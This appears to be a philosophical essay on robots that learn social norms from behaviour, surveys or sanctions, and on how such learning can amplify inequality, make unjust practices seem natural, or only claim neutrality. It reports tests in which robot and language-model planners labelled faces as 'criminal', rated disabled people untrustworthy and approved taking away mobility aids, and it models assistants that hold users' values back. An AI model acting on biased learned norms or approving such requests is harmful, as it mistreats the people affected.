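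The maximiser can also remove a gap. If drivers yielded to A 90% of the time and to B 70%, it would yield to everybody and treat B better than the town's drivers do. If they yielded 30% and 10% of the time, it would yield to nobody. It widens the gap when the two rates fall on either side of one half, as they did in the experiments. A maximiser that learned only from the first cars in Goddard and colleagues' experiment (55.6% and 48.8%) would stop for every white pedestrian and no Black pedestrian, even though the difference may have been due to chance. The figures from Kahn and colleagues (59% and 49%) would have the same effect. At the kerb in the high-income part of Las Vegas, the maximiser would always stop for the Black woman and never for the white one.

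A machine that matches its records may preserve an inequality, increase it or remove it, and the drivers' behaviour alone doesn't determine which. So "reproduction" isn't quite the right word for what the argument's third premise leads to.

### Taking the group out of the data

Suppose the company makes the obvious repair and deletes the column that records each pedestrian's group, but keeps a record of where each encounter took place. The town has two crossings, X and Y. Of the B pedestrians, 80% cross at X and 20% at Y. For the A pedestrians, these shares are reversed.

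The car's only input is now which crossing it is at. At X, four in five pedestrians belong to B, so drivers yield there 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% of the time. At Y the proportions are reversed, and drivers yield 56% of the time. The car copies these rates. It therefore yields to A pedestrians, who usually cross at Y, 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6% of the time, and to B pedestrians 46.4% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 7.

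Drivers are more likely to drive on at X and to yield at Y, so the maximiser always yields at Y and never at X. Since 80% of A and 20% of B cross at Y, the gap in how often the car yields to each group is 60 points, three times the gap among the human drivers. The company can truthfully report that its car has no information about anyone's group.

| Who is driving | Yields to A | Yields to B | Gap in points |
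|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Imitator that sees the group | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Maximiser that sees the group | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Imitator that sees only the place | 53.6% | 46.4% | 7.2 |
| Maximiser that sees only the place | 80% | 20% | 60 |

In general, if g is the drivers' gap and s is the share of each group that uses its usual crossing, the imitator's gap is g(2s − 1)². The factor 2s − 1 is squared because the groups mix twice, first when the car averages over everyone at a crossing and again when each group spreads over both crossings. The maximiser's gap is 2s − 1, or 60 points when s is 0.8, regardless of g, as long as the yield rates at the two crossings fall on either side of one half. If drivers had yielded to A 51% of the time and to B 49%, a difference that nobody in the town would notice, the maximiser's gap would still be 60 points.

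The company could delete the place as well, but it may have good reason to keep it, such as a bend that hides pedestrians from view. A car that learns from camera images has no single column to delete, since clothes, skin and street all appear in the same picture. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found something similar to the effect of X and Y, in which algorithms for disaster response and for planning delivery robots' routes reproduced the segregation of the cities they worked in.

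Deleting the group label can make the problem harder to fix. A company that keeps it can see the −0.81 weight and set it to zero, so that the car treats everyone as it would treat an A pedestrian. The imitator would then yield to everyone 60% of the time, and the maximiser would always yield to everyone. But somebody at the company has to decide whether A's treatment is the right one to extend to B, because the records don't show that.

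### The reply that behaviour is not a norm

Defenders of norm learning can object that this unequal treatment is not a norm. In Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm needs a demand as well as a practice, and the town's drivers don't demand that others yield less often to B. If asked, nearly all would say that a driver should yield to anybody waiting at a crossing. A machine that had learned the town's norm would therefore record one rule for everyone, which drivers strongly demand but follow inconsistently.

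This is a good reply, and it succeeds in the invented town. The car would act on what people demand, not on how well they comply, so it would yield to A and B equally, and more often than the human drivers do. The reply rejects the argument's second premise, because records of what people demand needn't contain the inequality found in records of what they do.

Still, Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers copied one another, which complicates the claim that the pattern isn't a norm of any kind. If they did, the pattern may be what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm, which carries no "ought". That is less than a social norm, so the reply holds, but a machine that looked only for regularities people pick up from one another might well store this one.

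A larger difficulty is that people's stated norms leave most details open. They may agree that drivers should yield "when it is safe", but the car still needs to know how much braking is reasonable, and it would probably learn that from records of human drivers. If those drivers braked hard for A pedestrians and less readily for B, the coefficient of −0.81 could reappear in the car's definition of "safe". Likewise, New Yorkers might all agree that everyone should get the same room on the pavement, but few could say how many inches that is. An engineer would therefore take the distance from the footage, which includes the extra four inches.

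The reply therefore works best where the demand itself specifies what the machine should do. If the machine has to learn from practice what the demand requires, someone also needs to check whether that practice differs between groups.

### When people endorse the unequal rule

The reply fails altogether when people would defend the unequal treatment. Suppose an office robot arranges meetings and finds someone to serve the coffee. Women serve it at nine meetings out of ten. The robot's designers have read the objections to learning from behaviour, so they send round a questionnaire. Most of the staff, women included, answer that a woman should serve the coffee, because women are better hosts and it would be odd to ask a man. They also think less of a woman who refuses.

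This is a social norm by any definition in the field. As with the mealtime norm on the hospital ward, more data would only make the robot more certain, and a careful norm learner, like the maximiser, would ask a woman every time.

People bring such expectations to robots too. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes a study in which 84 men and 79 women preferred a female-presenting healthcare robot. In another study, participants assumed that a robot with female features knew more about dating norms, so they used fewer words to explain those norms to it than to a robot with male features. A hospital that asked its patients what they wanted might conclude that robot nurses should seem female. The review acknowledges that following gender norms can help robots interact better in the short term, but recommends that roboticists give up this advantage to improve society.

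A defender might doubt that many offices are like the invented one. Perhaps the staff would say, if pressed, that the most junior person should serve the coffee, and in this office the junior people happen to be women. Then the norm isn't about women, but the robot would still ask a woman to serve it at nearly every meeting. How many unequal practices people endorse, and how many they would disown, is also an empirical question, and the answer will differ from place to place. Descriptive norm learning can correct the practices people disown, if the robot asks about them, but it can't correct the ones they endorse, because its standard is the community's own judgement. Its defenders would have to add a moral limit from outside that judgement.

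A machine could learn from sanctions instead of behaviour or questionnaires, since people seldom punish what they don't mind, but the data would then also depend on who gets punished. Suppose that A and B pedestrians in the invented town each cross against the red light 1,000 times in a month, and that the police fine 20 of the A pedestrians and 60 of the B pedestrians. A machine that uses fines to measure how strongly the town forbids something will infer that the prohibition is three times as strong for B. If it instead counts each fine as a violation and assumes that the police catch everyone equally often, it will infer that B pedestrians break the rule three times as often. Both inferences are false, since the rule and the behaviour are the same for both groups. To detect the error, the machine would need a count of all the crossings, but a record of sanctions leaves out those that went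 unpunished.

### What happened when researchers tested robots

The yielding example is arithmetic, and a real system might behave differently. In an early test, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) examined an existing robot program built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The robot had to pick up blocks with photographs of faces on them and put them in a box. When told to "pack the criminal block in the brown box", it first chose the block with a Black man's photograph, although none of the photographs could show that someone was a criminal.

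According to Georgia Tech's published figures on the study, the robot picked Black men as "criminals" 10% more than white men and Latino men as "janitors" 10% more than white men. It was less likely to pick women than men when told to find the "doctor". Hundt said a well-designed system would have refused such instructions, even a flattering one like "doctor", because a photograph doesn't reveal anyone's profession.

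Part of the problem was how the choice was set up. A robot that must pick the face that best matches "criminal" will pick one, even if that face matches only slightly better than the others. This is the maximiser's rule again, and it does the most harm when the robot should pick none of the faces.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested the language models that roboticists have since begun to use for planning and "common sense". They followed SayCan, a method in which a robot has a fixed list of possible actions and a language model estimates how well each one fits the instruction. The robot chooses the action whose description l has the highest probability p(l | i) given the instruction i. SayCan also takes into account whether the robot can carry out the action, but Azeem and colleagues assumed it always could.

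They wrote sixteen prompts based on tasks from research on human-robot interaction. In some, the robot had to rate a person, for example by judging their security risk or trustworthiness as low, medium or high. In others, it chose between two people, for example when deciding whom to ask to serve coffee or take notes at a meeting. The researchers varied the description of the person by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. A model may favour whoever comes first in the sentence, so they ran each two-person prompt in both orders and averaged the results.

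All the models tested failed. For example, models rated people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In separate tests with free-form instructions, models approved harmful requests, including taking away people's mobility aids.

One of the prompts is about how far the robot should stand from a person, and the only options are close, moderate and far. If the robot copied New York's pedestrians in inches, it would reproduce only their four-inch difference. With three options, it may put nearly everyone at "moderate" and one group at "far", even if the model's probabilities for the two groups differ only slightly. Rounding to a few options can therefore exaggerate a small difference in distance, as the maximiser did with yielding.

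These tests are limited evidence for the reproduction argument. Azeem and colleagues deliberately put each person's identity into the prompt to find out what would happen if a designer let that information through. They studied the models' outputs, not robots working among people, and their models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently. The models also learned from enormous amounts of text by people from many places, rather than from the norms of a particular ward or office, so a defender of norm learning could fairly say that neither study tested the kind of machine Malle and colleagues have in mind.

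But the two kinds of machine may not stay distinct. Surveys are slow and expensive, and Azeem and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Soh in which a language model predicts whether people would find certain robot tasks acceptable. An engineer who accepts that behaviour is not a norm, and so wants to know what people demand of one another, could ask a language model instead of surveying people. The robot would then get its norms from the same sort of source that rated "mute" people as untrustworthy.

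Azeem and colleagues also cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that developers at each stage of the supply chain tended to call fairness important but treat it as somebody else's job. Those who built models left it to those who built applications, who left it to those who built the models. In the invented town, the people who collected the records could blame the drivers for the gap of 20 points, and the people who chose the decision rule could blame the records, even though their rule widened the gap to 100 points.

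## How a learned norm can come to look natural

A robot that speaks to someone else instead of to a patient in a wheelchair wrongs that patient each time, but the naturalization argument concerns the effect on people who watch. Critics expect that when nurses, porters and companions see the robot do what most of them already do, they will become a little surer that this is simply how a ward works. The habit would then be harder to break, even among staff who rarely deal with the robot.

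### Ideology and what goes without saying

Critics often call this sort of shared habit ideology. The word's many uses may have no common core, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025). It can mean a party's doctrine, a whole worldview, or false beliefs that support illegitimate power.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of ideology is useful here because it treats ideology as something that guides what people do. The philosopher Tommie Shelby had defined ideology as widely held beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent society and so sustain injustice. In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, Haslanger (2017) agrees that ideology sustains injustice but thinks that beliefs are only part of it. People who grow up in a society also absorb a language, a set of concepts and a sense of what to notice. She calls this shared stock of meanings a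 cultural technē. It lets people coordinate, as when everyone in a village knows whether an ear of corn is for eating, selling or worship. For Haslanger, an ideology is a technē that produces or sustains injustice by guiding people into unjust practices. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, she adds that an ideology can prevent people from recognising or creating things of value.

A nurse may speak to the companion of a patient in a wheelchair, rather than to the patient, because she has learned to see the companion as the person who does the talking. She needn't believe that people in wheelchairs can't answer questions, and would probably deny it if asked. An argument about what disabled people can do might not change her behaviour, since she already agrees with it.

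A belief can even be accurate and still help sustain a harmful norm. In *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!* (2007), Haslanger imagines a girl of about twelve who wants a crop-top because everyone knows that crop-tops are cute and that girls in track suits are dorks. Her parents tell her she is wrong. Yet the pupils' own attitudes largely settle who counts as cute or a dork at her school, so her description may be correct. Her belief helps keep that description true, and the school would be better if it were false. On one reading that Haslanger considers, when the parents say she is wrong, they are rejecting the division of girls into cute ones and dorks.

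A norm learner is in much the same position as the daughter. It correctly records that nurses speak to the companion, and by acting on that record it helps to keep the record correct. Haslanger quotes the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon on this difficulty: "the more inequality is pervasive, the more it is simply 'there'". For example, most people who care for children and for disabled or elderly relatives are women, and this can seem to justify further decisions about who should do the caring. The hospital robot makes such decisions by fetching a daughter at every mealtime.

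In *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word *doxa* for the experience of a social order as self-evident. People's ways of seeing fit the order so well that they don't think of it as one arrangement among others. Bourdieu summed this up in the line "It goes without saying because it comes without saying," which Gheorghiu (2012) used as the title of a thesis on him. He contrasted doxa with orthodoxy, in which people defend the received view and know that there are others.

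A norm can be doxa, ideology in Haslanger's sense, or both. Knocking on a patient's door may go without saying, as doxa does, but no one has pointed out an injustice that it sustains. The office staff who thought women should serve the coffee could give a reason for it, so their norm was closer to orthodoxy than to doxa, but it would still count as ideology. Talking past patients in wheelchairs is probably both doxa and ideology.

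### A claim about meaning and a claim about causes

The naturalization argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A community has an unjust practice that its members could change.
2. A machine learns the practice, and its makers present it as one of the community's norms.
3. People who read that label, or who see the machine follow the practice, come to regard the practice as more normal or more proper than before.
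4. People who regard it that way are slower to question it or to behave differently.
5. Therefore the practice lasts longer than it would have lasted without the machine.

The objection that a learned norm can come to look natural combines a claim about meaning, that calling something a "norm" gives it authority, with a causal claim, that machines slow social change.

The claim about meaning has some initial plausibility because "norm" can refer either to what people usually do or to what they ought to do. Malle and colleagues store these separately, as prevalence and force, but a nurse who reads "ward norm: speak to the companion" on a screen can't tell which is meant, so she may take a description for an instruction. In *Doxa y vida ordinaria*, a published conversation between Bourdieu and the literary theorist Terry Eagleton, Eagleton identifies a theme of Bourdieu's work that applies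 here, that language is at least as much an instrument of power and action as a means of communication.

A survey could test the effect of the label by showing some nurses "ward norm" and others "what staff did in March", with the same figures underneath, and asking both groups how proper the practice was. Testing the causal claim would take far longer, because researchers would have to follow wards with and without robots while the practice was changing, ideally assigning the robots to wards at random.

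Either claim could be true without the other. Nurses might think better of a practice because a robot follows it, and still drop it when a new ward manager objects. A robot might also slow change without altering anyone's opinion. If it always questions companions, they will keep coming to the bedside with the patient's details ready, and nurses in a hurry will find it quicker to ask them. Haslanger's account allows for this, since she thinks social structures consist of material things as well as shared meanings. Separate toilets for men and women, for example, keep that classification in use whatever visitors think of it.

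Haslanger (2017) argues in *Culture and Critique* that entrenched ideologies can withstand even changes in the law. If so, many unjust practices would last a long time even without a machine that learned them, and a critic has to show how much longer the machine makes them last.

### How a robot could hold a norm in place

Philosophers of technology have proposed several ways a robot that follows norms could sustain a bad norm. They base their case on social science research about people and did not test any robots.

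One explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many members of a group privately reject a norm but each thinks the others support it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among college students. Many disliked heavy drinking but thought they were unusual, and drank to fit in. In the 1970s the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strictly segregated neighbourhoods, which was a minority view. Nurses who whisper at night because each wrongly thinks the others mind noise are in a similar position.

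A robot could give such people false evidence that the norm is popular. Suppose the ward's staff have 20 conversations a day with accompanied patients in wheelchairs, and speak to the companion in 12 of them. A nurse who saw them all would see the practice 60% of the time. The hospital then adds a robot that always takes the more common action, so it speaks to the companion in all 20 of its own conversations. The nurse now sees the practice in 32 of 40 conversations, or 80%, though none of her colleagues has changed their behaviour or opinion. If the robot's conversations are added to the records it learns from, its estimate of the prevalence P will also rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

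Nurses who privately dislike the practice may then feel more alone and be less willing to say so. A questionnaire won't necessarily reveal their dislike, because people who hide their views from colleagues may hide them there too. Private interviews might reveal more.

This mechanism depends on whether the nurse treats the robot as evidence about people. She may think its behaviour reveals no more about her colleagues' opinions than a thermostat setting does. But if she is told that the robot learned from her colleagues, she has more reason to take its behaviour as a sign of what they want. Telling her honestly how the robot works could therefore strengthen the false impression, unless she is also told that it recorded what people did and not what they privately thought.

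In other cases everyone knows that the norm is bad and follows it anyway. The sociologist Allan Johnson called such norms *paths of least resistance*. People follow them because they are familiar and because deviating from them annoys others. A company's staff may sincerely believe that women and men make equally good managers and still listen less carefully when a woman gives instructions. A colleague who points this out risks making the others uncomfortable.

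If the company asks these employees how its robots should sound, they may recommend a masculine voice for the robot that gives instructions and a feminine voice for the one that looks after visitors. They are choosing what sounds right, with no wish to treat women worse, and research has found that people tend to hear male voices as more authoritative. But staff and visitors would then hear men's voices giving the orders every day. If the designers gave the first robot a feminine voice instead, some employees would probably find it irritating without knowing why, and the company might change it back after enough complaints.

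A machine can also keep following a norm after it has gone out of date. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 arrived, but a receptionist robot that had learned to greet people the year before would have kept offering its hand. Office dress changed more slowly. It became less formal partly because a few well-known executives wore casual clothes to work. Sociologists use the term *norm entrepreneurs* for people who break a norm and so show others that they can break it too.

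A norm entrepreneur at first looks like an offender. Suppose one nurse starts addressing her questions to patients in wheelchairs. The robot has hundreds of records of nurses who did otherwise, so it treats her conduct as a violation. If a colleague then scolds her for holding up the round, the robot has evidence of a sanction and may conclude that the norm is stronger than it had estimated. The first serious attempt at reform would then have made the old norm look stronger. People can make the same mistake. Haslanger observes that they easily disregard individual rule-breakers and often punish them.

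A robot that updated faster would copy the reformer, but it would also copy the nurse who has stopped knocking because she can't be bothered. It couldn't tell from behaviour alone whose example others will follow, or whose they ought to follow. Asking each nurse for her reasons would help more with the second question than with the first.

The training material can also be old. Some researchers have used children's stories to give artificial agents examples of good conduct, and even stories that are only ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that many parents have since given up.

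But machines don't always preserve norms. Voice assistants respond best to blunt commands, and in a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of users surveyed said they were rude to their assistants. This may be harmless in itself, but several researchers have reported that regular users begin to speak to people in the same blunt way. If the reports are right, the assistants have weakened a norm of politeness that their users would have liked to keep. Critics therefore need to show that a machine will preserve unjust norms in particular, and the mechanisms above make this likely only where the machine copies an existing practice.

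### How long an assistant could delay change

Even if a machine holds people back, the delay might be too short to matter. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, offers a way to calculate the delay. The paper is about personal AI assistants that learn each user's values, but the mathematics would be similar for a robot that learned the habits of a ward.

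Their model has three main quantities. E stands for the values that would serve a person best under present conditions, V for the values she holds, and M for the assistant's memory of her values. In the full model each is a list of numbers, but here one number is enough. The person adjusts towards E at a rate w. The assistant updates its memory towards her values at a rate λ. Because it advises her on the basis of that memory, it also pulls her back towards it with strength α. The two equations are

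dV/dt = w(E − V) − α(V − M)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Suppose conditions move steadily at a speed v. After a while the person and the assistant's memory will move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the memory to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so it trails the person's values by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls her back by α times v/λ. To keep moving at speed v in spite of this, she needs a forward pull w(E − V) equal to v + αv/λ. Dividing by w gives her distance behind conditions:

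E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

Tomašev and colleagues write this lag as v(α + λ)/(λw), which is the same expression, with a minus sign because they measure V − E.

Let v be 0.01 per step, w be 0.1 and λ be 0.05. These values are invented, but they show how the parts interact.

| Pull of the assistant, α | Speed of its memory, λ | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
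| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Without the assistant's pull, the person is 0.1 behind conditions, which is 10 steps at this speed. With a pull of 0.2, she is 0.5 behind, or 50 steps. If a step is a week, she reaches a given point almost a year after conditions do, instead of ten weeks. Giving the assistant a faster memory removes most of the extra delay, but an assistant that updates too fast may follow every passing mood, like the robot that copied a careless nurse.

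The person may not notice the delay. Her assistant's memory is v/λ, or 0.2, behind her values, and this distance doesn't depend on α. A strongly influential assistant therefore seems to match her values just as well as a weakly influential one. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their present values, so she has no reason to use it less as she falls further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

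So far the assistant delays change but doesn't reduce its final speed, because conditions move at v whatever people think. But social conditions consist partly of what other people think. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also let E move towards people's average values, at a rate κ. If outside pressures alone would move conditions at speed u, the steady speed becomes

u / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ at 0.1 and the other values as before, society moves at half of u when there is no assistant, because people who lag behind hold back their institutions. With α at 0.2, it moves at a sixth of u. Each person's assistant slows change in everyone else's surroundings, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. This is the model's closest match to the critics' fear that learned norms will make a social order harder to change.

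The model can't show that the fear is justified, because it assumes that the assistant pulls people back. If α is zero, the assistant causes no delay. The model shows how a pull would accumulate, but experiments are needed to find out whether there is one.

E also measures social fit rather than justice, since it stands for the values that bring a person success and cooperation in her surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that these values are right, and they accept that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary. Suppose a hospital loses a third of its nurses and begins to reward speed above all else. The values that fit the ward would then shift towards talking past patients, whether or not they use a wheelchair. An assistant that had learned from how nurses behaved before the cuts would slow this shift, and patients would be better off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge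 this kind of case, giving the erosion of human rights protections as an example. The model would also count a reformer ahead of her time as badly adapted, since it measures only her distance from E. A critic who uses the formula must therefore argue separately that conditions are moving in the right direction.

### Whether machines change moral judgements

The roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams looked for an effect of this general kind in experiments they reported in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). They studied what happens when a robot asks someone to clarify a request. In many dialogue systems, the robot can do this before any part of the system has checked whether the request is acceptable. For example, if a visitor tells a robot to throw away a patient's glasses and there are two pairs on the table, the robot may ask which pair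 he means, which suggests that it is willing to throw them away.

Jackson and Williams found that questions like this misled people about what the robot was willing to do and weakened their sense that the norm against the action applied in that situation. The result supports the general idea that a robot's conduct can affect moral judgement, even when the robot makes no argument. But the norm weakened in this case was one that protected people. The critics need evidence that a robot can make an unjust norm look stronger, and that the effect lasts.

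Tomašev and colleagues cite three later studies of language models that found larger or longer effects on opinion. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a brief conversation with an AI reduced conspiracy believers' belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

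These studies make it hard to maintain that α is always zero. Jakesch and colleagues' experiment is probably the most relevant, because someone who asks for help with writing isn't looking for an argument about policy. But all three studies used language models, and persuasion in text is different from a robot quietly joining in a habit. The study of conspiracy theories also shows that a machine's lasting influence can weaken a conviction as well as entrench one.

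There is therefore reasonable evidence that machines can change people's judgements, but little that people come to see a practice as natural because a machine has learned it. The survey about the label "ward norm" would be an inexpensive way to start testing the second claim.

### Why progressive norms may not help

In *Machine Morality, Moral Progress, and the Looming Environmental Disaster* (2021), Ben Kenward and Thomas Sinclair argue that machines that encode today's moral consensus risk reinforcing it and so inhibiting moral progress. Drawing on research in psychology, they argue that attempts to encode progressive norms instead may also inhibit progress. They think the problem is especially serious for the climate and ecological crisis, because they consider prevailing norms inadequate and better ones urgently needed.

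For example, a robot in a staff canteen that learned the diners' habits would suggest beef on Thursdays, because most of them have it then. A robot with more demanding environmental norms might mention the emissions each time someone ordered beef. Some diners would change their order, but others would resent a lecture from a machine and might start to defend a lunch they had never thought much about.

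This dilemma is real where people endorse the existing norm, as they did in the office where women served the coffee, but less serious where they would disown the practice if they noticed it. A robot that asks a patient in a wheelchair what she wants for lunch doesn't lecture anybody, and most nurses would find it hard to object. How a robot departs from a norm may matter as much as whether it does. A designer can also leave some choices to people, for example by having the canteen robot list the dishes without recommending any.

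### What happens when someone writes the norms down

Defenders of norm learning have a more direct reply to the naturalization argument. An unspoken norm is hard to criticise because nobody has stated it, but someone has to state a norm to give it to a robot in the form that Malle and colleagues propose. The entry for the ward might read: "Ward nurses; patient in a wheelchair, companion present; put questions to the companion; force +0.4, prevalence 0.60." A nurse who had followed this norm for years without thinking about it might be embarrassed to see it in writing.

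Malle and colleagues themselves suggest something like this. Before a robot works on a ward, they would have it propose actions in a simulated one, where people from the community correct it. The robot could compare corrections from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for an explanation. If the nurses had told it to put questions to adult patients, and then corrected it for questioning one in a wheelchair, it could show them the instruction and the correction. Malle and colleagues remark that this might lead teachers to reflect on "limitations, biases, or contradictions in their own norm system" and raise them for discussion.

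This is a strong reply to the worry about doxa, because doxa depends on norms going unstated. The first item in each entry also helps, because it names the community the norm belongs to. A list that gives one norm for this ward and a different one for the ward upstairs makes it hard to believe that either is simply natural. Haslanger would have reason to welcome this. She notes that women who work both at home and outside it often see how each place could improve because they know the other, and she recommends making everyday practices explicit so that people can evaluate them.

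The reply is still a prediction, since Malle and colleagues say only that the exercise may prompt reflection and that their approach has yet to be fully tested. It also depends on people's answers containing a contradiction. The office staff who wanted women to serve the coffee answered consistently, so their robot would have no inconsistency to point out. The reply also doesn't help with a machine that has learned its norms from video footage, because it stores them as millions of numerical weights rather than as entries that someone could read.

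Writing a norm down can give it more authority. Once a habit that nurses followed without thinking is written in a document, a manager can cite it when somebody departs from it. In Bourdieu's terms, doxa may give way to orthodoxy rather than to criticism. Haslanger also doubts that reasons and debate are enough to change a practice, because people learn what counts as a good reason partly from the practice itself. For example, a nurse might read the entry about wheelchairs and sincerely reply that companions give quicker answers.

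Whether people challenge the norms on the list depends largely on who sees it and what they can do about it. If only the engineers and the ward manager read it, the patients it concerns have no chance to object. A hospital would probably get more complaints by pinning the list up in the day room under the heading "What we do at present" than by keeping it in the robot's settings under "Norms".

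## Why choosing to describe existing norms is not neutral

The company that made the robot can say that it took no side on how nurses should treat patients and only recorded what they already did, much as a hospital might pin up a list headed "What we do at present". Critics who make the neutrality argument reply that choosing to record existing practice was itself a political choice.

"Neutral" can mean several things. A company is neutral in *procedure* if its own opinions about which norms are good don't affect how it finds out what the norms are. It is neutral in *effect* if its robot leaves no group better or worse off relative to the others. It is neutral in *justification* if people could accept its reasons for building the robot this way whatever they think a good ward or a good life is like. A referee who applies the offside rule strictly to both teams is neutral in procedure but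 not in effect, because her strictness hurts the team that relies on fast forwards.

### Green's case against the neutral engineer

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) replies to data scientists who say that taking political stances isn't their job. He defines politics broadly, as anything that affects who gets what, when and how, so a program that helps decide who gets a job offer or where the police patrol is political. He argues that nobody can be neutral, and that trying to be neutral favours the status quo.

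The claim that nobody can be neutral is mostly about procedure. Scientists must choose their questions, and where they live and work affects the choice. Green suggests that a desert society may learn a lot about evaporation and little about ice, while a tundra society does the reverse, even if scientists in both follow every rule of objectivity. He adds that this doesn't make their findings arbitrary. Likewise, a robot's record of how often nurses knock may be accurate, but somebody decided to record knocking and not how long patients wait for painkillers.

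The claim that neutrality favours the existing order is about effects. When cars began to crowd American streets in the 1920s, many cities turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts. The engineers retimed traffic signals to keep cars moving, assuming that efficient traffic was good for everyone. The historian Peter Norton, whom Green cites, argues that they helped turn streets into places where pedestrians didn't belong. The engineers didn't outlaw walking, and some of them probably thought they were solving a mathematical problem.

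Green's main example is software that predicts crime. Employers who withhold wages take more than all burglars and other thieves combined, according to research he cites, but the police rarely pursue them. A program that learned from police records would therefore send officers after burglars rather than these employers. Similarly, a norm learner that relied on arrests would estimate that the city's residents disapprove of burglary far more than of withholding wages.

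Green quotes the philosopher Roberto Unger, who held that no set of practices and institutions can be neutral among conceptions of the good. The robot company might justify its choice by saying that it values smooth cooperation and respects local custom. Many people would share these values, but a patient who would put up with a slower round if the nurses spoke to her may not accept them as reasons.

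Applied to descriptive norm learning, the neutrality argument takes a different form for each sense of the word.

| Sense of "neutral" | What the company might claim | The critic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "We only measured the norms." | Measuring norms requires decisions about whom to ask and how many must agree. Several answers are reasonable and they yield different norms, so the result depends on the company's judgement. |
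| Effect | "We changed nothing." | The robot acts on the norms it learned. Some people gain from those norms and others lose, so the robot helps one side. |
| Justification | "Anyone could accept our reasons." | The company must think that following existing norms is worth more than changing them. People who lose by the norms can reasonably disagree. |

The argument about effect is weaker than Green makes it sound. He writes that neutrality preserves the status quo, but a norm learner can also change it. In the invented town, a car that followed the drivers' stated norm would have ended their unequal treatment of pedestrians. Green also counts the choice not to act as political because it preserves existing systems, but many people would deny that a bystander takes a side by doing nothing about an injustice. His claim is more convincing when applied to a company that builds a machine, because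 the company has acted and the machine then takes part in the practice.

If every option is political, an engineer can't work out what to build instead just from knowing that norm learning is political. Green seems to accept this. He doesn't expect all data scientists to share one political vision, and wants them to state their commitments and judge their work by its effects on people's lives. In another version of the essay, in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), he says he doesn't intend to halt data science, though he warns that the change may be uncomfortable.

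### Five decisions behind one polite request

Philosophers of technology have imagined a western European company that installs a robot to greet its visitors. People there commonly expect anyone entering a workplace to take off sunglasses or a scarf that hides the face, and remind those who forget. The robot follows this norm and politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. Most do so without hesitation, but a Muslim woman who wears a niqab, which covers the face except for the eyes, has good reason to object. A hijab leaves the face visible, so a robot that applied the rule correctly would not ask a woman to remove one.

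Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, 700 in group P and 300 in group Q. If 90% of P and 10% of Q endorse the rule, it has 630 + 30 = 660 supporters, or 66% of the staff. Malle and colleagues require only that "enough" people share a norm, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

| How the company counts | Support | Does the robot learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, 60% needed | 66% | Yes |
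| Everyone together, 75% needed | 66% | No |
| P and Q weighted equally, more than 50% needed | 50% | A tie |
| A majority needed in each group | 90% and 10% | No |

The company has to choose a community as well as a threshold. The robot will mostly deal with visitors, and if P makes up 40% of them and each group's views stay the same, support among visitors is 42%. In general, if p is the share of the community that belongs to P, support is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Support for the rule reaches 60% only if P makes up at least 62.5% of the people the company decides to count.

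The result also depends on who responds. If everyone in P fills in the questionnaire but only half of Q does, the company receives 850 answers, 645 of them (75.9%) in favour. That passes the stricter threshold, although nobody has changed their mind. People in Q may have been too busy to reply or doubted that replying would do any good.

The wording of the question can also change the result. If the company asks employees whether visitors should uncover their faces, 66% say yes. If it asks whether most of their colleagues expect visitors to do so, nearly everybody in both groups could truthfully say yes, since they know what P thinks. If it asks about a woman in a niqab, many people in P who had been thinking of sunglasses might say the robot should leave her alone.

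Instead of asking for opinions, the company could show people photographs of visitors, have them mark whether each face is covered, and apply the rule to the answers. This would probably give a stricter robot, even though it seems more objective. Suppose 20 of 100 visitors have their faces covered. People who only report what they see will mark all 20. If the company instead asks whether each visitor is breaking the rule, people may excuse the man with a cold who is wearing a mask, the woman in a niqab and the courier who has just come in from the snow, and mark perhaps eight. A robot trained on the factual answers would ask 20 people to uncover their faces, compared with eight for a robot trained on the judgements.

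Finally, the company has to choose which period to take data from. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many European workplaces required visitors to wear face coverings. A robot that learned from those months would ask visitors to put one on.

A careful company could settle all this without favouring P or Q on purpose. It could also fix the threshold before seeing any answers, so that nobody can adjust it to get the rule they want. This makes the procedure fairer, but the company still has to choose between thresholds such as 60% and 75%, which are both defensible. At 75% it also has to decide what the robot should do by default, because the rule fails with 66% support, and its opposite, that the robot should let visitors keep their faces covered, fails with at most 34%.

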